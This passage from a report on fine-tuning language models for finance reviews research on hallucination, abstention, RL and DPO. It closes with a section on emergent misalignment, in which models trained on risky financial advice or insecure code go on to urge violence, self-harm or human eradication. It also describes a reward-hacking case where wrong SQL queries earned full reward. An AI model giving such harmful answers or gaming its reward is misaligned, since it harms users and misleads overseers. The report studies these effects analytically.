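Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a more general theory in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that pre-training produces some false statements even if every training text is true, and that the usual tests then discourage developers from removing them. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

The first part of the argument compares writing an answer with judging one. Let V be the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible but wrong ones. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid responses, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are wrong responses picked at random. A language model can take this test if we count a response as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of wrong responses. Kalai and colleagues prove that

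rate of wrong output ≥ 2 × (share of test items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof considers the two ways to misjudge an item:

- If the model accepts a wrong response, it must have given that response a probability above 1/|E|. Accepting 10% of the wrong responses therefore means generating them more than 10% of the time.
- If the model rejects a valid response, it has given that response too little probability, and the missing probability must go elsewhere. The rejected valid responses can hold at most |V|/|E| between them, so most of the remainder goes to wrong responses.

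The factor of 2 arises because each kind of item makes up half the test. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all accepted responses and how often they occur. Pre-training tends to keep δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by rescaling those probabilities.

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, so a model that has not seen that birthday cannot reliably tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pre-trained model should get at least 20% of them wrong. Loan fees are similar, since one bank's fee is a poor guide to another's.

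This result explains less about fine-tuning. The full version of the bound subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, this term is about 0.12. With 3,500, as in the arithmetic model's training set, it is 1.4, which makes the lower bound negative and so meaningless. Li and Liu's base model also shows that a model can have considerable restraint before financial training. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable, since a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Glia's Strict Mode comes close to this design.

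The second part of the argument applies more directly to a bank's tests. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always a better strategy than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Aveni's comparison with advisers' records had the same flaw.

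Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50%, the penalty for a mistake is one point, and at 90% it is nine. A bank that wanted fee answers only when the model was at least 99.9% likely to be right would deduct 999 points for each mistake. The method depends on the model having a usable estimate of its own accuracy. Kalai and colleagues do not train models under different scoring rules, so their account of why hallucination persists remains an argument about incentives.

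### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues tested abstention by taking the training set that was half unknown facts and replacing the answers to those facts with "I don't know". The fine-tuned model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those answers right. The table shows these results as shares of all the questions, with each model at its best stopping point.

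| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with a one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% | 43.0 | −14.0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% | 36.3 | 13.9 |

Abstention training removed more than half of the wrong answers, but it also removed some right ones. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore rank the more cautious model lower, but a penalty above about 0.2 points per mistake would rank it higher. Accuracy on the questions it answered held steady at 61.8% after 50 passes, so relabelling the unknown facts seems to have prevented the damage from long training. Even so, a wrong-answer rate of 22.4% across all questions is far too high for customer replies.

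Another remedy is to leave facts the model doesn't know out of the training answers. Gekhman and colleagues found that this prevented most of the loss from long training without lowering peak accuracy. The model did better overall when it trained on facts it sometimes got right than when it trained only on facts it always got right, because this improved its recall of similar facts.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to longer answers in *Stick to What You Know*. They split each training answer into separate claims, wrote five questions about each claim and collected two answers per question from a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. If the Qwen model could not recall a claim consistently, another model removed it from the training answer. About a fifth of the claims that required factual knowledge failed this test.

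After fine-tuning on the edited answers, the share of supported claims in the model's biographies of 500 people rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. On a broader set of 500 subjects, it rose from 76.6% to 84.2%. But the model refused to write 252 of the biographies, compared with 4 after ordinary SFT. The number of supported claims in the biographies fell by about half, while unsupported claims fell from roughly 9,000 to 2,000. The refusals mostly concerned people about whom the ordinary SFT model had made things up, although on the broader set the model also refused some well-known subjects. A bank may accept more refusals in return for fewer unsupported claims, since it can pass refused questions to staff.

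Removing unknown facts doesn't help when the training is meant to teach new ones, so Kaplan and colleagues tried self-distillation. They first trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a copy. They then trained it on known and new facts together, with a penalty for moving its token probabilities away from the copy's. The model learned the new facts almost as well as with ordinary SFT, but accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 percentage points instead of 15. On 15,000 general instruction examples, the drop was 1.7 points instead of 7.4. Nobody has yet shown that protecting existing knowledge this way also stops a model from inventing a cash flow figure.

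### Supplying the figures

Becker and colleagues consider retrieval or continued pre-training better suited than SFT for adding new facts. With retrieval, the bank can change a fee in one document instead of retraining the model. Li and Liu also recommend retrieval because it would give the model real amounts to use, but they did not test it. Their style model invented currency amounts in 83 of 120 summaries even though the source texts contained real ones. Retrieval may therefore do little for a model that fine-tuning has already taught to make up figures. A program could compare the amounts in a finished answer with those in the source, but it would catch errors only after the model had made them.

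General models use the figures in a document well if they are large enough. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FAITH*, took sentences from the 10-K reports of 453 large American companies and hid one figure at a time. The models had to restore it from the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences. In the main test of 2,406 hidden figures, Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9%, but Llama 3.1 8B restored only 47.5% and Qwen 3 8B 30.6%. These two small models are about the size that many firms fine-tune, although the test included no finance-specific models.

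Even the best result would mean about 4,400 wrong figures in every 100,000, though some of those errors may come from flaws in the test. Zhang and colleagues kept a hidden figure only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged the context sufficient to restore it. In a pilot study, human experts disagreed with 11 of 287 such unanimous judgements, or 3.8%. Requiring unanimity also removed cases on which the models disagreed, so the remaining questions are probably easier than those an analyst would meet.

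The mistakes differed from the memorised amounts in Li and Liu's study. Llama 3.3 70B often found the right number but left out its scale, for example writing "$150" instead of "$150 million". Correcting this alone would have raised its score from 37.0% to 57.7%. Other errors came from incomplete calculations. One hidden figure was the price a fund had paid for a 90% share in a venture that bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude took 90% of the purchase price and answered $55.9 million. Gemini used the tables to work out that the property carried about $39.7 million of debt, subtracted the debt before taking 90%, and reached the correct answer of $20.2 million. A reviewer could easily accept the wrong answer because it is based on a calculation.

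FAITH does not measure whether a model declines to give a figure when the data is missing, because it is meant to include only figures that a model could restore. A model that always supplies a number is therefore not penalized for doing so. A bank could adapt the method to its own documents by deleting the relevant rows from the tables and counting how often the model still produces a figure.

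## Adding reinforcement learning: a model that explains mortgage decisions

The SFT loss penalizes an invented figure about as much as a harmless synonym. Reinforcement learning (RL) can penalize the invented figure more, because the developer decides how to score each answer. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) combined the two methods to train a small model that recommends whether to approve a mortgage and explains why. RL raised the accuracy of its recommendations to loan officers from 75.7% to 84.5%. The researchers intended a final round of RL to change only the tone of messages to applicants, but it also changed many of the decisions.

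### Reference answers from GPT-5

In the workflow Cheng and colleagues describe, the model recommends a decision, a loan officer reviews it and makes the final decision, and the applicant receives the outcome with an explanation. The officer needs a precise account of the risks, while the applicant needs plain language and practical advice. The model has to write for both without changing its recommendation.

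The data came from mortgage applications that American lenders reported for 2024 under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Each record has 41 input variables, such as income, property value and loan amount, plus the lender's decision. The public data omit detailed credit histories. The researchers converted each record into a short text and removed the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex, but a sample application in the paper still includes the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood. A lender would have to examine that variable closely, because it can act as a proxy for race.

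The data contained no explanations, and expert-written ones would have been expensive, so the researchers had GPT-5 write them. For each application, GPT-5 produced an explanation and a decision. If the decision differed from the lender's, the researchers used a second prompt to tell GPT-5 that it had been wrong and ask for a new explanation, written as if this were the first assessment. Because there were only two possible decisions, this prompt revealed the right one, and GPT-5 had to justify it. On the test set, GPT-5 got only 64% of decisions right when writing for loan officers. If its accuracy was the same on the training cases, roughly 36% of its first attempts needed the second prompt.

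These training answers come from another model, and Cheng and colleagues describe no review by a loan officer or compliance officer before training, so a compliance department would not call them approved outputs. The only human judgement in them is the lender's decision, which, like the warranty records, shows what the firm did but not whether it was right.

The base model was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. The researchers trained it with LoRA on 30,000 cases, half approvals and half denials. SFT taught it to write its reasoning first, then the explanation, then the decision. GPT-5's answers did not include its reasoning, so the SFT loss covered only the explanation and the decision. Because the explanation comes before the decision, RL can reinforce explanations that lead to correct decisions.

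### Scoring the model's own answers

Cheng and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model samples several complete answers to the same prompt and training compares them with each other. If there are G answers and answer j earns reward r_j, its advantage is

A_j = r_j − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

Suppose the model assesses one application eight times and gets six decisions right, receiving a reward of 1 for each right decision and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.75. An answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, which is 0.25 for a right answer and −0.75 for a wrong one. Training makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. If all eight decisions are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that application.

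The full objective, which training maximises, is

J = average of min(ρ_j A_j, clip(ρ_j, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_j) − β × KL(new model ‖ previous model)

Here ρ_j is the probability of answer j under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. The clip function limits this ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Once a good answer has become more likely by a factor of 1 + ε, raising its probability further brings no additional gain in that update. The last term is a KL penalty.

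The study used three rewards:

- **Decision:** 1 if the decision matches the lender's, otherwise 0.
- **Readability:** 1 if the explanation is at or below an American eighth-grade reading level, otherwise 0. A standard formula calculates the level from the length of sentences and words.
- **Politeness:** four times the share of tokens in polite phrases such as "thank you", up to a maximum of 1.

The decision stage of RL trained the model on 15,000 applications using only the decision reward, and alternated between prompts for officers and for applicants. The tone stage used 1,000 applications, the applicant prompt, and the sum of the other two rewards. Each stage trained its own LoRA matrices, and the tone stage left those from the decision stage fixed. Loan officers would use the model from the end of the decision stage, while applicants would receive messages from the model trained in both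 stages.

### Results at each stage

Lenders approved about 75% of the applications in the data, so a program that approved everyone would be about 75% accurate. The table compares the model at each stage with GPT-5 and with three conventional statistical methods, which give the same decision regardless of the reader.

| Model | Accuracy, officer prompt | Accuracy, applicant prompt |
|---|---|---|
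| Base model | 62.7% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| After SFT | 75.7% | 71.7% |
| After the decision stage | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| After the tone stage | 85.1% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| XGBoost | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 88.1% | 88.1% |

SFT greatly improved the base model but left it no better than approving every applicant. All of the improvement over that rule came from the decision stage of RL. Cheng and colleagues did not try RL without SFT, so we can't tell from the study whether the model needed GPT-5's answers.

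GPT-5 did badly partly because its prompt contained no sample decisions and did not mention that lenders approve most applications. When it wrote for officers, it denied 36% of the applications that lenders had approved. The researchers also sampled GPT-5's answers but used greedy decoding for their own model. The results are therefore weak evidence that a small trained model is better than a large one with a good prompt.

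XGBoost and gradient boosting, which combine many small decision trees, were more accurate than the language model at every stage. A lender that needed only the decision would use one of them. Even 84.5% accuracy means disagreeing with lenders on 15,500 of every 100,000 applications.

The researchers describe accuracy after the tone stage as essentially unchanged. With the applicant prompt, however, lenders had approved 83.0% of the applications the model approved, down from 89.8%, while the model approved 96.7% of the applications lenders had approved, up from 88.9%. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, stayed at 0.893 and so did not reflect the change. If lenders had approved 75% of the test applications, the model went from approving about 30% of the applications they had denied to approving about 59%.

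By the same calculation, the version for applicants approves about 87% of all applications and the version for officers about 74%, so at least 13 in every 100 applicants would receive a message that contradicts the recommendation the officer saw. A friendly, simple note is probably easier to write when the news is good, and the tone rewards did not penalise a changed decision. The decisions changed even though the matrices from the decision stage stayed fixed, because the new matrices altered the explanation and the decision follows from it. A bank could avoid the problem by giving the model the officer's final decision and asking it only to write the message.

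### Whether the explanations are true

Three experienced loan professionals each compared explanations from the base model and the trained model for ten applications. They preferred the trained model's explanations in 24 of the 30 comparisons (80%, with a 95% interval from about 63% to 90%). Their average rating for how well the explanation fitted the decision was 2.2 out of 5 for the base model and 3.9 for the trained model. The base model makes far more wrong decisions, so part of this preference may be for better decisions rather than better explanations.

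The researchers asked members of the public which message they would rather receive as the applicant, and participants chose the trained model's message in 418 of 536 comparisons. On the test set, the base model approves about 58% of applications and the trained model about 87%, so some participants may simply have chosen the message that approved the loan.

The tone stage made the messages easier to read. Their average reading level rose from grade 6.9 to 9.4 during the decision stage, whose reward ignored style, and the tone stage lowered it to 6.0. Politeness fell during the decision stage, and the tone stage restored it only to the base model's level.

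None of the three rewards measures whether an explanation is true. Cheng and colleagues argue that rewarding correct decisions selects for explanations grounded in the case, because the decision depends on the explanation. But the decision also depends on the application and the model's reasoning, both of which come earlier in the text. The model could reach a denial while reasoning and then write any explanation that leads to one. Researchers could test for this by altering the explanation and seeing whether the decision changes. They could also compare the model's explanations with lenders' stated reasons for denial, which are included in the public mortgage data.

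A reward for correct results can reinforce a wrong method. At the investment firm Bridgewater, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026, *Putting Task Expertise into RL to Achieves State-of-the-Art on Text-to-SQL*) trained models to turn questions into database queries. The usual reward is 1 if the query returns the same result as a reference query. In a pilot run, 32.8% of these rewards went to queries that were not fully equivalent to the correct one. For example, one query averaged the prices of individual items instead of whole orders, and passed because every order in the test database contained a single item.

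Zhu and colleagues reduced the reward for such queries. They also penalised the model if it did not list the rules that came with each question and check its query against them. Correcting the errors in the training data had brought accuracy to 88.55%, and the new rewards raised it to 91.37%. A mortgage lender could similarly penalise explanations that cite figures absent from the application, but it would have to write that rule before training.

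### What a reference model protects

Developers often limit unwanted changes with a KL penalty towards a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the model after SFT. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the same for the reference model. The KL divergence is

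KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over all answers y of π(y | x) × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the price of moving away. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so the reward minus β log(π / π_ref) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging this gives the solution:

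π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here r(x, y) is the reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model answers the question about early repayment with A (probability 0.9) or B (probability 0.1), and the developer's reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. With β = 1, B's weight is 0.1 × e, or about 0.272, and A's remains 0.9. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probabilities in the third column. With β = 0.1, B's weight is 0.1 × e¹⁰, or about 2,203.

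| Answer | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 0) | 90% | 76.8% | 0.04% |
| B (reward 1) | 10% | 23.2% | 99.96% |

The calculation is the same whichever answer is true. If B is the bank's real policy, the strong penalty (β = 1) leaves 77% of customers with the wrong answer, because the reference model usually gave it. If A is the real policy and the reward favors B by mistake, 23% of customers get the wrong answer under the strong penalty, and almost all do under the weak one. A KL penalty therefore protects customers from a bad reward only where the reference model was already right.

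The penalty can also preserve faults that SFT introduced. If a developer used Li and Liu's style model as the reference, the penalty would lower the new model's score for no longer inserting "USD 3.3 billion" into summaries. RL also can't easily find answers that the reference model almost never gives. If an answer has a reference probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0, it reaches a probability of only about 2% at β = 0.1. In practice, the model might never sample that answer, so training would have nothing to reward.

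In the mortgage study, the formula penalises distance from the previous version of the model instead of a fixed reference. This makes each update smaller but does not limit the total change. If every round reached the optimum, each would multiply the probabilities by exp(r/β). Ten rounds at β = 1 would have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1, raising the 10% answer's probability to 99.96%. Real updates stop well short of the optimum, but over many updates the model can still drift far from the SFT version.

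### Learning from preferred answers

A bank may not be able to write a formula for a good reply, but its compliance staff can usually say which of two drafts is better. Older methods first train a reward model to predict such choices and then run RL against it. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both steps. It starts from the solution above, rearranged to express the reward in terms of the two models:

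r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

DPO assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The term with Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out. If staff preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, the loss is

L = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training can use a stored set of comparisons and doesn't need new answers from the model. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat RL with a reward model at summarising and dialogue.

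The DPO loss depends on how the probability of the preferred answer changes relative to that of the rejected one, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. The loss starts at 0.693, when the model and the reference are identical. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one reduces the loss to 0.626. Halving the probability of the preferred answer and cutting that of the rejected one to a tenth reduces it to 0.616. A bank that used DPO would therefore need to check how often the model still gives the preferred answer, and what it says instead. A comparison also records only which draft was preferred, so if both drafts contain the wrong fee, one of them still becomes the preferred answer.

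### Forgetting and generalising

RL may keep a model close to its base model even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They ran SFT and RL with dozens of settings, then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. When performance on the new task was similar, the RL models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost much more. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss of earlier abilities.

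Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the trained model and its base, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small experiment with images. They attribute RL's advantage to the source of its training answers. RL trains on answers the model has just written, which were already reasonably probable, whereas SFT trains the model to produce answers from another source, however improbable they were. When the researchers removed RL's penalties for wrong answers, training on the model's own correct answers still kept it closer to its base than SFT did.

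The image experiment separated the effect of the training method from the effect of the answers used for training. A small network classified handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even number counted as a correct answer for an even digit. The researchers calculated which set of correct labels was closest to the network's existing predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network did about as well as RL. A bank might therefore get part of the benefit without RL if staff chose and lightly edited the model's own drafts instead of writing replies from scratch, but the researchers did not test this.

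RL also seems to cope better than SFT with new conditions. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared the two methods on tasks that included visual navigation, then changed the rules or the images. The RL models carried over what they had learned, while the SFT models appeared to have memorised the training rules. But the RL models had gone through SFT first, which the paper reports was necessary to stabilise the format of their answers. RL can't supply a fact the model lacks, such as a bank's new fee.

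*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes the gap to training data and tries to close it by filtering the SFT examples. It also cites evidence that small models can reason better after SFT on a stronger model's answers than after RL. Cheng and colleagues used this kind of SFT, with answers from GPT-5, and still gained nearly nine points from RL. However, GPT-5 was a poor teacher for this task because it was weak at predicting lenders' decisions.

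### How much RL adds in finance

The gain in the mortgage study is large compared with those in other financial work. *QuantEval* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tried each method separately on DianJin-R1-7B, a finance model with 7 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with rewards for correct answers and proper format. The table gives accuracy on two existing finance tests and on two parts of the paper's own test.

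| Training | FinanceIQ | FinEval | QuantEval knowledge | QuantEval reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 58.7% | 50.3% | 42.8% |
| RL only | 69.2% | 64.2% | 51.8% | 44.1% |
| SFT only | 72.2% | 70.5% | 53.2% | 47.8% |
| SFT, then RL | 77.9% | 72.7% | 52.2% | 48.4% |

SFT alone beat RL alone on every test. Adding RL after SFT helped most on FinanceIQ, where it raised the score by 5.7 points. On QuantEval, it raised the reasoning score by 0.6 points, about 5 questions out of 855, and lowered the knowledge score by 1 point, about 7 questions out of 660. Kang and colleagues interpret the drop as a trade-off between reasoning and recalling facts, but warn that differences of one to three points may be noise.

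Better software around the model can improve its output more than RL does. In *FinanceHarness*, Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026) built a system that gives a model search, calculation and analysis tools for writing investment research. They graded its reports on 400 questions against detailed marking criteria. The same Qwen model scored 25.3% with a search tool alone and 32.4% with the full system. GRPO then raised the score to 32.8%, but this 0.4-point gain could easily be chance, because the standard error of the 32.4% score is 0.8 points. The reward relied partly on another language model's opinion of the reports, and the researchers trained on only 172 examples, so we can't infer much about what RL could do with more data.

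Bridgewater had more success with a model that filters documents for its investors. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026), the developers' own account, describes six tasks, such as judging whether a news article matters to an investor or finding where the standard text in an email begins. The investors wanted at least 80% accuracy before they would trust a system in their daily work. General models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged about 50% with simple prompts. Instructions written by experts raised their accuracy to the mid-70s, and the best reached 78.2%.

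The developers started with Qwen3-235B, which scored 44.8%. GRPO raised this to 73.48%, still below both the investors' threshold and the best general model. Three further changes brought it to 84.66%. The developers alternated batches of examples from the six tasks, changed how the training clips large updates, and added a penalty for moving away from a "teacher" model:

r = reward − β × average(log p_student − log p_teacher)

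The average is over the answer's tokens. The teacher was an earlier version of the same model, and every 20 steps the developers replaced it with the current version if accuracy on validation examples had reached a new high. Accuracy was 72.39% without the penalty and 81.55% with the original base model as a permanent teacher. Replacing the teacher with better versions raised accuracy further, as the KL formula would suggest.

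Many of the labels that Bridgewater first bought from non-experts were wrong. The developers trained a model on these labels and had investors review only the examples where the model's output differed from the label. This saves expert time, but it misses any wrong label that the model learned to reproduce.

All these figures come from the developers' own tests, as The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes. The investors found 84.7% good enough for choosing what to read, although at that rate the model would mishandle about 15,300 in every 100,000 documents. A bank answering questions about fees would need a far lower error rate, because its customers may act on a wrong answer before anyone at the bank reads it.

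## How flawed training examples change a model's wider behaviour

Bridgewater's 84.7% applies only to the six tasks on which its developers tested the model. Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers on subjects that the training was not meant to affect. In one such change, called emergent misalignment, a model trained on harmful examples from one narrow field begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In 2025 Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on risky financial advice, so their experiments are directly relevant to firms that fine-tune models on advice to customers.

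### From insecure code to risky investments

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, recount that the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated human eradication, all in reply to prompts unrelated to programming. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, reports that two controls, secure code and insecure code framed as educational, had no such effect. The educational control suggests that flawed code alone doesn't cause the change and that the intent implied by the examples also matters.

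The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight questions they had picked for showing interesting behaviour, but only 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues replaced the code with bad advice on medicine, extreme sports and finance. Each set had 6,000 examples, according to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026). *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a financial set of the same size and describes the answers in it as subtly risky, such as putting emergency funds into volatile assets or borrowing to speculate. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, reports that Turner's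 team got 40% misaligned answers from a model with 14 billion weights, while 99% of its answers remained coherent. The effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights.

In most of these experiments, GPT-4o gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish. However, one of the eight standard questions asks how to make a quick buck, and a model trained on reckless investing could give a misaligned answer without any wider change in its behaviour. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses* therefore counts only answers outside the field of the training data.

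Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used a wider test of 168 questions from outside the training fields. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on the risky financial advice and sampled eight answers to each question. Of the 1,344 answers, 34.5% were misaligned, compared with 26.8% after training on the medical advice and 27.3% after the sports advice. A control model trained on sound medical advice gave no misaligned answers in 112 attempts, but it was tested on different questions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar effect in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Training on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

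### Why a narrow lesson spreads

If every training example gives reckless advice about money, a model can reduce the SFT loss by learning to give reckless advice only about money or by learning to give it in general. LoRA with r = 1 was enough to produce the effect in Turner's experiments. The term it adds, θ_B θ_A x, is a fixed direction, θ_B, multiplied by a single number, θ_A x, that depends on the input. To keep the change narrow, that number would have to be large for questions about money and close to zero for everything else, but training only on financial questions never pushes it towards zero for other questions.

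The general lesson may also be easier to learn. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, report that a later paper by Soligo and colleagues found that a generally misaligned solution consistently reached a lower loss than a narrow one. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model learns during pre-training to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss by making bad advice more probable, but it also brings out the character's other habits.

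Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to compare 2.1 million features of GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. One feature that became more active was normally strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the feature changed the models' behaviour.

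In a different model, Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 attention heads, the parts that pass information between tokens, by their contribution to misalignment. Three of the top five were the same after medical, financial and sports training. When they replaced the outputs of the top five heads in the finance-trained model with the base model's outputs, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5%. Replacing random heads had no such benefit. The test used only nine prompts, so the exact reduction is uncertain.

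Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that misalignment is a single general disposition. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training data in the base model's internal representation. After training, answers tended to be more harmful the closer the prompt was to the training data (the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73). The internal directions linked to misalignment were similar after medical and financial training (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but nearly unrelated after financial and insecure-code training (0.18). Rewriting the same bad examples in another format, such as presenting advice as code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half.

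The judge's scores correlated only moderately with human scores (0.60), but the finding is still useful to a bank. A model trained on flawed investment advice is more likely to go wrong on pensions or debt than on translating a sentence, so testers should begin with related subjects.

### How many bad examples it takes

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in training sets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code answers were insecure. At 5% bad data, the feature linked to malicious characters was already more active, although the ordinary test still found no misaligned answers. The researchers warn that staying below 25% does not guarantee safety, because other work has changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

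Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, trained GPT-4o on finance, health, legal and coding examples, of which 10% to 90% were correct. Outside coding, their charts show a noticeable effect on the model's morals only when more than 75% of the data was wrong. The paper calls the effect of 10–25% bad data insignificant in one place and dramatic in another, so a bank can't use it to set a threshold for how much bad data is acceptable.

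The type of error matters as well as the share of examples that contain errors. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and subtle errors are harder for reviewers to catch. But the researchers had instructed GPT-4o to write the wrong advice, whereas mistakes in a firm's records come from people who were mostly trying to be right. When the team trained GPT-4o on incorrect mathematics and vulnerable code that people had written, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned as long as the model remained coherent, and its feature for malicious characters was barely active.

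This is probably the most reassuring result for a regulated firm, although none of the human datasets contained financial advice. Advice that an employee slanted to earn commission may be more like the deliberately bad examples than an honest algebra mistake is. For instance, records from the years when British banks mis-sold payment protection insurance would include many fluent recommendations of a policy the customer didn't need.

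Low rates of misaligned answers are also hard to interpret. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, trained models on harmless but odd preferences and classed 5.9% of coherent answers as misaligned in one case and 4.5% in another. They conclude that harmless data can cause emergent misalignment. The judge may also have mistaken some strange answers for malicious ones. A bank that finds a 5% rate should therefore read the answers before deciding what went wrong.

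### Reversing the effect

Further training on good examples can undo much of the damage. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

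*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on how much such quick recoveries prove. In its experiments too, a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but differences in answer length between the datasets explained most of the effect. When answer lengths were matched, the models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered as the training data changed. A bank that repairs a model should therefore test it again after the next round of training.

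Stopping training earlier may prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their training runs. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before it appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein could not inspect intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of its misalignment and kept 97.7% of its task performance.

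Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, and the correlation with size was stronger after medical training (0.90) than after insecure code (0.67). Other results fit this less well. Bad advice affected much smaller models in Turner's experiments, and Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size across eight open models and 13 training sets. They measured eight behaviours, including deception and flattery, and calculated each shift as

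Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

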